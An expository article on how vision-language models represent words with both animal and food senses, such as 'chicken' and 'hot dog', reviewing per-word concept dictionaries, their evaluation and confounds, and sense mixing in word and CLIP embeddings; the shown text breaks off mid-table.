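# Animal and food senses of one word in vision-language models: how they come to be mixed and how the mixture is detected

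## Background: words with two senses and the models that represent them

Many English words, such as "chicken", "lamb" and "salmon", name both an animal and its meat. "Dog" ordinarily names an animal, but "hot dog" names a sausage in a bun. A vision-language model, a neural network that processes both images and text, processes such words in both senses. For example, "chicken" can appear in a caption for a photograph of a hen in a farmyard or a roast on a plate. The model represents words and image patches as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers want to know how much the vectors for the animal and the food are mixed, and how to detect the mixing.

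### Senses, homonyms and compounds

A sense is one of the meanings of a word form. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey of research in linguistics, psychology and computing, distinguishes two ways a form can have several senses. In polysemy the senses are distinct but related, while in homonymy unrelated meanings share a form by accident, as when "match" means either a stick for lighting fires or a sporting contest.

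"Chicken" is a case of polysemy. Haber and Poesio illustrate it with a chicken that pecks for seeds near a barn and a chicken that comes seasoned, with potato wedges. The bird is the primary sense, and its name has extended to the meat by metonymy, the use of a word for something closely associated with what it first named. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) combines the two senses in the sentence "The chicken is chirpy and delicious," which sounds odd because "chirpy" describes the living bird and "delicious" describes the meat. Such oddness is not a decisive test of whether a word has two senses, since "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos" sounds fine even though "interesting" describes the content and "weighs two kilos" describes the physical object.

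The shift from animal to meat is also regular. Haber and Poesio's survey uses a definition from the linguist Apresjan, by which a word shows regular polysemy if at least one other word has two senses that differ in exactly the same way. "Lamb" and "rabbit" both fit. A large body of text therefore contains the same shift in many words, and a model trained on it could in principle learn the shift once for all of them. The survey also cites work that found 27 cases of English polysemy in 14 languages.

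"Hot dog" is a compound, a word made of two or more simpler words or stems. In most English compounds the last part names the kind of thing, so a doghouse is a kind of house. A hot dog is not a kind of dog, however, and the food sense belongs to the compound as a whole. "Dog" alone can also mean the sausage, though it usually needs "hot" in front of it. Merriam-Webster lists this informal short form as the last of ten numbered senses of the noun *dog*, with the example "bought two dogs and a beer".

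Whether the animal and sausage senses of "hot dog" count as related is debatable. Haber and Poesio regard the boundary between polysemy and homonymy as vague, because relatedness is judged either by speakers' intuitions or by the word's history, and both are poor guides. Experiments on readers provide another criterion. Liu reports that the senses of a polysemous word often prime each other, meaning that one makes the other easier to process, whereas the meanings of a homonym inhibit each other. Distantly related senses behave more like homonyms, and the senses of "hot dog" may well do the same.

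Polysemy is common in English. Trott and Bergen (2023), who contrast "pet chicken" with "roast chicken", estimate that about 84% of words are polysemous and about 7% are homonyms. Haber and Poesio cite lower estimates, 40% of frequent words for polysemy and 4% for homonymy. The gap is probably partly due to the vague boundary, but on either estimate a model that could not handle several senses per word would fail on a large part of the vocabulary.

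### Models that match and models that write

Vision-language models come in two main kinds. One kind matches images with text, and its best-known example is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of an image and a text from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a single vector. Both vectors lie in one shared space, so that a photograph and a sentence become comparable. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

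cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

Each step of CLIP's training uses a batch of N images and their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairings. It multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor and uses the results as scores for choosing which of the N texts belongs to each image and which of the N images belongs to each text. The loss is the average of the errors in these two directions. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the real pairs with more than a billion false ones.

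CLIP's training objective applies to whole captions, not single words. A caption such as "roast chicken with potatoes" gets one vector, and training only moves that vector closer to its own photograph than to the others in the batch. Users can still classify images with CLIP by embedding the names of the candidate classes and choosing the name closest to the image. A bare label such as "chicken" must then represent both the bird and the meat.

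The other kind of model writes text about an image. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, describe the typical design as three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a light connector that joins the two. LLaVA, the model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, is a popular open example. A CLIP encoder supplies image features Z, and a trainable matrix W converts them:

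H = W Z.

The vectors in H, known as visual tokens, have the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors, so the model can take them as input alongside the words of a question or an instruction. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the connector as a small multi-layer network instead of a single matrix, but it serves the same purpose. In the version that Parekh and colleagues tested, the image is divided into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and the connector outputs 576 visual tokens, one for each patch.

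Most of such a system already exists before its parts are joined. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, LLaVA's training keeps the CLIP encoder's weights fixed. It adjusts the connector and, in later stages, some of the language model's weights, using pairs of instructions and answers about images, many of them generated by the language model GPT-4. Captioning models of this design are trained on next-token prediction, which means that they learn to assign a high probability to the next word, given the image and the words so far. Unlike CLIP, such a model has to produce the word "dog" or "chicken" itself, at a definite place in the sentence, and researchers can inspect the vector from which the word comes.

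### Inside the language model

A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as one unit. "Dog" is a single token in the captioning model that Parekh and colleagues studied most closely. This token appears in any caption that contains "hot dog", and it may also appear in a caption about a puppy.

A language model processes its tokens through a stack of layers, each of which is one round of computation with its own weights. That captioning model's language model has 32. At every token position the model holds a vector, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Parekh and colleagues write this as

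h(l+1, p) = h(l, p) + a(l, p) + m(l, p),

where h(l, p) is the hidden state at layer l and position p, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of the MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. It computes its contribution at position p from the hidden states at p and all earlier positions, including visual tokens, so an earlier word "roast" or image patch showing a plate can affect the state at "chicken". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the units between the two matrices, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

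After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. If "dog" has by far the highest score, the model will almost certainly produce it as the next word of the caption.

Each hidden state in the captioning model consists of 4,096 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a way of pointing in that space, and the inner product of a hidden state with a direction of length one measures how far the state extends that way. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as that the object in view is edible. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction. Each neuron also measures the hidden state along a direction, which is set by the first matrix of the MLP. "Unit" here means either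 a neuron or a direction.

### A shared word, a shared unit and a shortage of dimensions

Polysemy is a property of words, while the similarly named polysemanticity is a property of the units in a model. A neuron or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several distinct concepts, such as poetry and dice. A model uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, which requires the features' directions to overlap. Superposition is a leading explanation of polysemanticity, since a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature, but polysemanticity can also have other causes.

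| Claim | What it is about | Term | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word has two senses | A word in a language | Polysemy, or homonymy if the senses are unrelated | Dictionaries, speakers' judgements, odd sentences such as the one about the chirpy chicken |
| A unit responds to both senses | One neuron or direction in one model | Polysemanticity, if the unit responds to the two concepts themselves | The unit's activation on animal inputs and on food inputs |
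| The model is short of dimensions | A whole layer or activation space | Superposition | More features than dimensions, with overlapping directions |

A neuron can respond to both senses even when the model has enough dimensions to represent them separately. Suppose a space has two dimensions, with "animal" pointing along (1, 0) and "food" at right angles to it along (0, 1). A neuron that adds the two coordinates is equally active for a hen and for a roast, so anyone who looked at that neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But a second neuron that subtracts the food coordinate from the animal coordinate gives 1 for the hen and −1 for the roast (before any nonlinear function), so the space still contains the information that separates them.

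*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers a neuron that is active for "bank" meaning a lender and for "bank" meaning a riverside. The neuron may simply be responding to the shared word form, in which case it represents only that word form. Standard measures nevertheless attribute the overlap to superposition, as if the model had stored two unrelated concepts in one neuron. The same doubt applies to any neuron that is active for both "pet chicken" and "roast chicken", so the table counts a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds to the concepts themselves.

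The word "dog" has two senses in English even if no unit in a model mixes them and the model has enough dimensions for all its features. For example, a model could have one direction for the animal and another, at right angles to it, for the sausage, with no neuron active for both. Its other features could all fit into the remaining dimensions without overlap. Real models need not be arranged this way, and only measurements on a particular model can settle how its units behave.

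Parekh and colleagues studied the hidden states from which their captioning model produced the token "dog", some for pictures of animals and others for pictures of hot dogs. They decomposed these states into a small number of recurring components. The food sense had its own component, separate from those for black dogs, brown dogs and puppies.

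## What a captioning model holds when it says "dog"

The hot-dog component comes from CoX-LMM (concept explainability for large multimodal models), a method that Parekh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Earlier methods of this type looked for concepts inside image classifiers, and researchers could interpret those concepts only through the pictures associated with them. A captioning model also has an unembedding, so researchers using CoX-LMM can interpret the same vector through both pictures and words. The method handles one word at a time, which keeps the number of concepts small enough for a person to review them all.

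### Collecting the hidden states

Most of the experiments use DePALM, a captioning model that joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model OPT-6.7B through a connector that compresses each image into 10 visual tokens. Training changes only the connector, so OPT keeps the weights it learned from text alone. Any difference in how OPT's layers represent animals and sausages must therefore come from its text training and the visual tokens.

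The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, of which about 120,000 serve for training. Parekh and colleagues keep an image for "dog" if the word appears both in the model's caption and in the human one. With t for the word, f(X) for the model's caption of image X and y for the human caption, the set is

{X : t ∈ f(X) and t ∈ y}.

This leaves 3,693 training images. The filter checks only the word form, so it accepts photographs of sausages in buns as well as photographs of terriers, and nothing in the procedure labels which is which. If the two senses can be separated later, the difference must come from the hidden states themselves.

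For each image, the researchers find the first position in the model's caption where the output is "dog" and copy the hidden state there from layer 31, the last layer before the unembedding. This state includes what all the earlier layers contributed. The 3,693 states, each with 4,096 numbers, form the columns of a matrix Z.

The same method works for expressions of several tokens, such as "traffic light" or "cell phone". The researchers search the captions for the whole expression and take the state for its last token. "Hot dog" could therefore have had its own matrix. The case is informative because choosing "dog" put the animal and food senses into one matrix.

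### Splitting each state into a few components

The next step is dictionary learning, which approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned set:

Z ≈ U V.

The columns of the matrix U are the 20 concept vectors, u₁ to u₂₀. V has a column for each image, with 20 weights for how much of each concept vector goes into that image's hidden state.

Many pairs U and V would fit about equally well, so the result depends on what else the method requires of them. Parekh and colleagues use semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, or Semi-NMF. Ordinary non-negative factorisation allows no negative numbers anywhere, which rules it out here because hidden states contain them. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in Z and U and forbids them only in V. The full problem is to minimise

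‖Z − UV‖²_F + λ‖V‖₁, subject to V ≥ 0 and ‖u_k‖₂ ≤ 1 for every k.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squares of all the entries of Z − UV. The second term is the sum of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers set to 1. It penalizes every weight, so the solution tends to use few concepts per image. The condition V ≥ 0 means that a concept such as "animal" can be absent from a hot dog's state or present to some degree, but never present in a negative amount. The last condition limits each concept vector to length one. Without it, the algorithm could reduce the penalty without changing the product by making a concept vector ten times longer and its weights ten times smaller.

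The number 20 was chosen because it was generally the smallest number of concepts that cut the reconstruction error to half or less of its value with no concepts. That value is the sum of the squared lengths of all the states, so the 20 vectors may leave up to about half of it unexplained. A weak trace of the other sense could lie in the unexplained part and go unseen.

For a new image the concept vectors stay fixed, and the method solves only for the weights:

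v(X) = the v ≥ 0 that minimises ‖z_X − Uv‖² + λ‖v‖₁,

where z_X is the new image's hidden state.

A small example shows why this differs from simply measuring the state along each direction. Let a space of two dimensions have the concept vectors

u_animal = (1, 0) and u_food = (0.6, 0.8).

Both directions have length one, and they overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. The state (0.6, 0.8) is purely food, but its inner product with u_animal is 0.6, so measuring it along the animal direction alone would suggest that it is more than half animal. The decomposition instead fits weights to both directions together so that their weighted sum reproduces the state. Without the sparsity penalty, the only exact solution is 0 for animal and 1 for food. With the penalty at λ = 1, the food weight shrinks to 0.5 and the animal weight stays at 0. For a state ten times as long, the penalty also reduces the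 food weight by 0.5, but that is only 5% of the weight.

The state (1.6, 0.8) is one part animal and one part food, as a photograph of a terrier looking at a sausage might produce. Semi-NMF without the penalty gives it weights of 1 and 1. Two older methods that Parekh and colleagues compare cannot split it into these two parts. K-means describes each state by its nearest cluster centre. The mixed state is equally far from (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), but the method must assign it to one of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) can mix its vectors freely but requires them to be at right angles. If it used (1, 0) for the animal, its other vector would have to be (0, 1) or its opposite, and neither is the food direction, (0.6, 0.8).

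The overlap also affects the heat maps that Parekh and colleagues made for LLaVA-1.5, whose visual tokens correspond to patches of the image. They took the inner product of a concept vector with the state of each visual token and plotted the results over the picture. In the two-dimensional example, the food vector would give a purely animal patch a score of 0.6. Such a map can therefore highlight the wrong patches even if the decomposition separates the concepts perfectly.

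### Interpreting the components

A concept vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, which CoX-LMM interprets in two ways. It shows the five images with the largest weights for the vector, and it multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to score each token, treating the vector as a final hidden state. From the 15 highest-scoring tokens, it keeps the English words of at least three letters, leaving out function words such as "the".

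Besides the vectors for hot dogs, coat colours and puppies, the "dog" dictionary has one for long hair. Others correspond to dogs playing or running, a herd, and a cat and a dog together. Several can be active at once. For one test image of a dog, the largest weights were on the vectors for long hair, small dogs, and black and white colouring.

Parekh and colleagues measured the quality of such dictionaries in two ways. Word overlap is the average share of a concept's words that also appear in the list of another concept. If T_k is the set of words for concept k and K is the number of concepts, then

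Overlap(u_k) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{l≠k} |T_l ∩ T_k| / |T_k|,

averaged over all the concepts. The other measure is CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for a text. For each test image, the text is the word list of the concept with the largest weight. The scores for "dog" in DePALM were:

| Method | How it describes a state | Word overlap (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
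|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | A few non-negative weights | 0.086 | 0.610 |
| K-means | The nearest cluster centre | 0.501 | 0.599 |
| PCA | Weights on vectors at right angles | 0.004 | 0.559 |
| Simple baseline | The nearest of 20 actual states, chosen for their length | 0.371 | 0.546 |
| Random words | (no real concept words) | – | 0.519 |
| Human captions | (no concepts) | – | 0.783 |

The Semi-NMF words fit the images better than random words do, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but modest. Their CLIPScore is about a third of the way from that of random words to that of human captions, though a list of words is unlikely to match a sentence written for the specific image. Semi-NMF and K-means do not differ significantly in CLIPScore, so the reason to prefer Semi-NMF is that its concepts share fewer words. A typical K-means concept shares half its words with any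 other concept, probably because a cluster centre is an average of whole states and so includes everything that "dog" states have in common. PCA concepts share almost no words, but their words fit the images less well.

Both measures are averages, one over 20 concepts and the other over all the test images, and neither shows whether a word's senses are kept separate. A dictionary that mixed the animal and food senses of "dog" in one vector could still score well if the other 19 were good.

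The results hold up on other models. On LLaVA-1.5, whose language model, unlike DePALM's, was trained on images, the Semi-NMF dictionary for "dog" had an overlap of 0.149 and a CLIPScore of 0.595, against 0.537 for random words. CLIPScore might favor DePALM because both use CLIP, so Parekh and colleagues replaced DePALM's encoder with one trained to classify images and, in a separate test, with one trained to fill in missing patches. The scores for "dog" were 0.611 and 0.602, practically the same as before. Many of the concepts were similar too, which they take as a sign that the language model contributes much to forming them.

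They also repeated the analysis at every layer for "dog" and "cat". In the early layers, the words decoded for a concept matched its pictures no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably around layers 20 to 25, where the words became a usable guide to the concepts. The model may tell the concepts apart before then, since the pictures already fell into sensible groups in earlier layers, even though the decoded words made little sense. The unembedding matrix is made for final states and may decode earlier ones poorly.

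Even in layers where the words make sense, they describe the hidden state incompletely. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of hidden states in vision-language models, found that a state usually carries more information about a concept than the concept's name expresses. A text-only model receives the word "bicycle" as its own token, but a vision-language model gets the bicycle from the image, without a token for it. According to the study, the concept should therefore be spread over more of the vocabulary. The study describes a concept by a set of tokens that includes inflections, other names and translations, whereas CoX-LMM's filter removes the translations.

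### The check on 160 test images

The five top images show what a vector responds to most strongly. They give no information about the images further down the list, where a second meaning might turn up. Parekh and colleagues therefore ran what they call a preliminary study of polysemanticity on the "dog" dictionary. They labelled 160 test images by hand for four concepts that they knew to have vectors: hot dog, black dog, brown or orange dog, and bull dog. A vector counted as active on an image if its weight exceeded half of its maximum over the test images. Specificity is then the share of the active images that really show the concept:

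specificity = |C_top ∩ C_true| / |C_top|,

where C_top is the set of images on which the vector is active and C_true the set with the matching label.

The hot-dog vector reached 100%, the black-dog vector 93.3%, the brown-dog vector 76% and the bull-dog vector 50%. The bull-dog vector was also active for toy and stuffed dogs, which had already appeared among its top images. The brown-dog vector was sometimes active for dark dogs, though nothing in its top images or words had indicated this.

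The 100% specificity is the best direct evidence that the model's states keep the food sense apart from the animal, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Specificity here is what statisticians call precision, which ignores the images that a vector misses. If the test set contained 12 hot dogs and the vector was active on four of them and on nothing else, its specificity would be 100% even though it had missed eight. Recall, |C_top ∩ C_true| / |C_true|, would reveal the misses, but Parekh and colleagues do not report it. A cut-off at half the maximum also tends to favour precision, since it keeps only the strong activations. The cut-off depends on the largest weight among the test images themselves, so a single extreme picture can move it. This is a smaller worry than the missing recall, because the labels play no part in setting the cut-off.

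The image counts are probably also small. A specificity of 93.3% would correspond to 14 images out of 15, or 28 out of 30. If the hot-dog vector was active on ten images, for example, a vector with a true precision of only 74% would still get all ten right about one time in twenty.

The check also covers only whether the food vector stays inactive for animals. Finding out whether the animal vectors stay inactive for food would take a separate test. The brown-dog vector could well activate on sausages, which are also brown. The only false activations the researchers mention for it are on dark dogs, which is weak evidence against this, but they did not check the remaining 16 vectors. Some sharing between the senses is unavoidable because the model is about to produce the same word in every state in Z. Each state must therefore have a large inner product with the "dog" row of the unembedding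 matrix, whether the picture shows an animal or food.

Parekh and colleagues conclude that prominent or distinct concepts tend to get their own vectors, while rarer ones risk being superposed in a shared vector. Their four numbers fit this pattern, but the superposition may be in the dictionary rather than in the model. The model's space has 4,096 dimensions, while the dictionary has only 20 entries. Bull dogs and toy dogs could have separate directions in the model and still share an entry because the dictionary is too small to separate them. Larger dictionaries would help to decide this. The researchers tried 30 and 50 concepts for "dog", and the word overlap generally fell as the number grew, but they ran the specificity check only on the dictionary of 20.

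### The word before "dog"

There is a more basic doubt about what the hot-dog vector represents. It concerns the position at which CoX-LMM takes the state. Parekh and colleagues write the model's output at position p of the caption as

ŷ(p) = f_LM(h(1), …, h(p)), with h(p) = Emb(ŷ(p−1)),

where Emb turns a token into its input vector. The state they collect is the one whose output is "dog", and by this equation its input is the word before. In "a hot dog on a plate" that word is "hot". In a caption about an animal it is usually something else, such as "a", "brown" or "small".

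The hidden state at layer 31 is the input vector plus everything the layers added to it. In the hot-dog captions, this sum starts from the vector for "hot", and some of that vector remains at the end unless later layers cancel it. A decomposition could therefore find a separate component for the hot-dog captions even if the hidden states contained no information about food beyond the word "hot". The same may be true of the colour components, since "black" often comes right before "dog" in captions about black dogs. This explanation is inferred from the equations, and no measurement yet shows how much of the separation it accounts for.

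The objection has limits. The image led the model to write "hot", so some part of the network had already distinguished the sausage from the animal. It is still unclear whether the hot-dog vector encodes that distinction or only reflects that the previous word was "hot". The top images cannot settle this, because the captions for the hot dog pictures also have "hot" before "dog".

Another experiment by Parekh and colleagues comes close to a control. They built a dictionary from the states of visual tokens instead of caption words. Visual tokens come before the caption, and each token attends only to earlier ones, so no caption word can influence them. For each image, they took the first visual token whose final state had "dog" as its top-scoring word, which gave 1,752 states. Six of the 12 concepts they show resembled concepts from the caption words, which supports the view that much of the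 structure comes from the image. Their discussion does not mention hot dogs, but the selection may have filtered some out, because a visual token over a sausage might well have "hot" as its top-scoring word.

A proper control would vary the picture and the preceding word independently. One would show the model photographs of hot dogs and of animals, and start half of the captions for each kind with "a photo of a hot" and half with "a photo of the". One would then use the existing dictionary to compute the weights of the layer-31 state at the last word of the opening. Some of these states would not lead to "dog", but the weights are defined for any state. If the hot-dog weight depended on the picture when the opening was the same, the vector would carry information from the image. If the weight rose after "hot" whatever the picture showed, the vector would mostly reflect the previous word.

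"Chicken" would be a good companion test because its food sense needs no special word before it. Captions could use "the chicken" for both a hen and a roast, so the preceding word would already be the same. Parekh and colleagues report individual scores for eight words, "dog", "bus", "train", "cat", "bear", "baby", "car" and "cake", and none of them is regularly used for both an animal and its meat. "Hot dog" is probably the easier case, because "hot" signals the food sense and a sausage in a bun looks nothing like a dog.

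### Per-word dictionaries after 2024

A year later, the same research group returned to these dictionaries in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) to study how a model's concepts change when further training specialises it. They trained models on captions that mention places, colours or sentiments, and compared the dictionaries from before and after. They used K-means with 20 concepts per word, because cluster centres are easy to add and subtract.

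For each original concept u_k they took the set A_k of images on which it was the most active concept, and averaged the change in those images' hidden states:

Δ_k = (1/|A_k|) Σ_{m∈A_k} (b_m − a_m),

where a_m is the state for image m in the original model and b_m the state in the specialised one. Adding Δ_k to u_k gives a prediction of the new concept. On LLaVA-1.5, most of the shifted concepts shared more words with their counterparts in the specialised model than the original concepts did. The prediction worked better where the individual images had moved in similar directions, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.65 depending on the type of caption.

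Khayatan and colleagues included "dog" among their words, and two of the 20 concepts in its dictionary were hot-dog concepts. When the team followed all 20 through the training, in a smaller model of the kind used for CoX-LMM, these two drifted less than the others. The food vectors therefore behave differently from the animal ones when the model changes. The food sense also gets its own vectors under K-means, so the separation does not depend on Semi-NMF.

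The preceding word could also explain this result. Training on colour or place captions may change which words the model puts before "dog" for the animal, whereas the food sense still requires "hot". The follow-up takes its states from the same position as before, so the same objection applies.

Khayatan and colleagues also used concept vectors to change what a model writes, which the original study had not tried. To make captions gender-neutral, they added to the hidden state the difference between a gendered concept and its nearest neutral one. In LLaVA-1.5 this turned 632 of 794 gendered captions neutral, compared with 232 when they used one average vector for all images. The advantage was smaller on two newer models, at 300 against 134 of 926 captions for Qwen2-VL-Instruct and 315 against 237 of 815 for Idefics2. The obvious next experiment for "dog" is to add the difference between a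 hot-dog vector and an animal vector. This would have to be done well before layer 31, the last layer, because a change there affects only the word produced at that position. Khayatan and colleagues found that layer 20 worked best for captions. The group's next paper, *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025), computes a separate adjustment for each input and no longer learns a dictionary per word.

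Per-word dictionaries cannot show whether "dog" in "hot dog" shares a food component with "cake", because each word has its own dictionary. The CoX-LMM study acknowledges this limit. Work from 2026 tends to build one large dictionary for everything. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) does so for LLaVA-NeXT-8B with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary and describes each state by a few active entries. The paper classed 639 of the first 1,000 entries as textual, 85 as visual and only 19 as multimodal.

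*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (2026) starts instead from a list of words taken from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It uses CLIP to find captioned images that match each word and others that do not. The concept vector is the average hidden state for the matching examples minus the average for the rest. A list of word forms has one entry for "chicken", however many senses the word has. If the matching images include both hens and roasts, the average will blend them into a single vector because of how the researchers built the dictionary, even if the model itself represents the two separately.

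## How training on text and captions mixes the senses of a word

Training itself can produce the same kind of blend. It adjusts a word's vector for every text or picture that goes with the word, whichever sense the word has there, so the vector ends up close to an average over the senses. Researchers worked this out for text some years before CLIP appeared.

### A weighted sum of senses

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single static vector, which is the same in every sentence. They learn the vectors from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector looks like when the word has several senses. Their main example is "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argue that

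v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …,

where the weights α are not negative, and v_tie1, v_tie2 and so on are the vectors that the senses would have if each were a word of its own. To obtain those vectors, someone would have to go through the whole text, replace every "tie" with "tie1", "tie2" or "tie3" according to its sense, and train again.

The weights depend on frequency. If a word has two senses that occur n₁ and n₂ times, then

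α₁ = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂) and α₂ = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂).

If 70% of the occurrences of "chicken" in some text were about food, the word's vector would be roughly 0.7 times the food vector plus 0.3 times the bird vector.

The proof rests on a simple model of how text arises. Each short stretch of text has a topic, which is a vector c, and the probability of a word w in that stretch is proportional to exp(c · v_w). Words whose vectors point towards the topic are therefore the likely ones. Under this model a word's vector is approximately

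v_w ≈ L · (the average vector of the words in the windows around w),

where L is a matrix that is the same for all words. The windows around "chicken" fall into two groups, one about farms and one about kitchens. The average over all the windows is the average of the two group averages, weighted by the size of each group, and multiplying by L keeps those weights. Nothing in the argument requires the senses to be related, so it applies to a homonym like "match" as much as to "chicken". It also applies to "dog", whose windows include some in which the word before it is "hot".

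Arora and colleagues tested the result with invented words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced both members of each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the new word. Each invented word had two "senses" with known vectors. With ten pairs, the trained and predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7. That is high for vectors with 300 dimensions, since two random ones have a similarity close to 0.

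For real words, the evidence is weaker. The researchers built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, then checked whether the word's vector was close to some combination of these sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. The fit may not be closer because a dictionary paragraph is a rough substitute for all the uses of a sense. The check also doesn't test whether the weights match the frequencies of the senses, because any combination of the sense vectors would pass.

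Arora and colleagues describe the senses of a word as lying in "linear superposition", meaning only that the word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors. "Superposition" can also mean storing more features than there are dimensions, but two sense vectors can add up to one word vector even in a space with dimensions to spare.

### Recovering the senses from the sum

A sum does not reveal its parts, since infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the same v_tie. The way out is that senses recur across words. The clothing sense of "tie" appears in the same kinds of text as "shoe" and "jacket", so a direction that helps to build the vectors of those words should help to build "tie" too. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for one set of directions A₁, A₂, … from which they could build the vectors of all words at once:

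v_w = Σ_j α_{w,j} A_j + η_w, with at most k of the weights α_{w,j} different from zero.

Here η_w is the remaining error. This is sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning like the Semi-NMF that Parekh and colleagues used, but the data are one vector for each of many thousands of words instead of many hidden states for one word.

The method worked best with about 2,000 directions and k = 5. For "tie" it found one direction near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "season" and "league", one near "scoreline" and "goalless", and one near "wires" and "cables". The fifth was near "operatic" and "soprano", which is a mistake. Most of the weights were positive although the method allowed negative ones, which gives some support to Semi-NMF's requirement that no weight be negative.

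Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise. The directions in a word's expansion tend to be quite different from one another, so the squares of their weights add up to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. With many directions, some weights must be small, and a small weight could just as well come from noise. For the same reason, a sense that accounts for only 2% of a word's uses would be hard to find from the vector alone, since its weight is about 0.02.

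Arora and colleagues tested the method on 200 words with several senses, describing each sense by eight related words. For each word, the algorithm picked four senses from a list of 20, some of them true and the rest from other words. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its picks were right. Graduate students who were non-native English speakers performed about as well on the same test. The method can therefore undo much of the mixture, at least for senses as different as a cricket bat and the animal.

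### Edible animals in static vectors

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tested words that name both an animal and a food, such as "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey". They trained one classifier to identify animal words and another to identify food words, using the word2vec vectors of words that had only one of these senses. They then applied the two classifiers to the words with both senses, expecting a positive result from each.

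They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regression and two runs of a small neural network all scored 0.88 for "animal" and only 0.36 for "food". The classifiers recognised only the predominant sense of each word, identifying mainly-animal words as animals and mainly-food words as food.

The scores fit this description well. Each test had 37 words for which "yes" was correct. If the classifiers made no false positives, an F1 of 0.88 corresponds to finding 29 of them, and an F1 of 0.36 to finding 8. The two counts, 29 and 8, add up to 37, as they would if both tests used the same 37 words and the classifiers put every word into exactly one class.

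This may look like evidence against the weighted sum, since a vector that contains both senses should give two positive answers. But a linear classifier could not easily give them. It computes a score w · v + b and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For a word vector v = p a + (1 − p) f, where a is the animal sense, f the food sense and p the share of the animal sense, the score is

w · v + b = p (w · a + b) + (1 − p) (w · f + b).

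A mixed word's score is a weighted average of the scores that the two pure senses would get. A classifier trained to tell animals from foods gives one sense a positive score and the other a negative score, so the sign of the mixed word's score usually matches the sense with the larger share. The classifier for food learns nearly the same boundary with the signs reversed. The two classifiers together can therefore detect only one sense even when the vector contains both.

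The choice of training words probably made the food score worse. According to Sommerauer and Fokkens, the pure foods included no animal-related items, not even "pork" or "beef". The classifier may therefore have learned a direction for fruit, vegetables and baked goods, on which roast chicken would not score very high. A better test would add meat words to the training foods and compare "chicken" with a bird that people rarely eat, such as "sparrow". A higher food score for "chicken" would mean that its vector contains some of the food sense, even if the score stayed below the threshold.

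### One caption for two kinds of picture

CLIP is trained with images instead of neighbouring words, and the result is again close to an average. Suppose many training images share the caption "chicken". A share p of them show live birds and have the embedding a, and the rest show dishes and have the embedding f. The caption has the text vector t, and all three vectors have length one.

To keep the calculation short, ignore the mismatched pairs in CLIP's objective and hold the images fixed. Training then looks for the t with the highest average similarity to its own images:

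p (t · a) + (1 − p) (t · f) = t · (p a + (1 − p) f).

The right-hand side is the inner product of t with one fixed vector. For a t of length one it is largest when t points the same way as that vector, so the best text vector is

t = (p a + (1 − p) f) / ‖p a + (1 − p) f‖.

The weights are the shares of the two kinds of image, just as in the theorem about text. The similarity of t to each kind of image follows from

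t · a = (p + (1 − p) a · f) / s,
t · f = (p a · f + (1 − p)) / s,

with s² = p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) a · f. The numbers below are illustrative, with a · f = 0.2 in every row. No one has measured these values for "chicken" in CLIP's training data.

| Share of live birds (p) | Similarity of "chicken" to the birds | Similarity of "chicken" to the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
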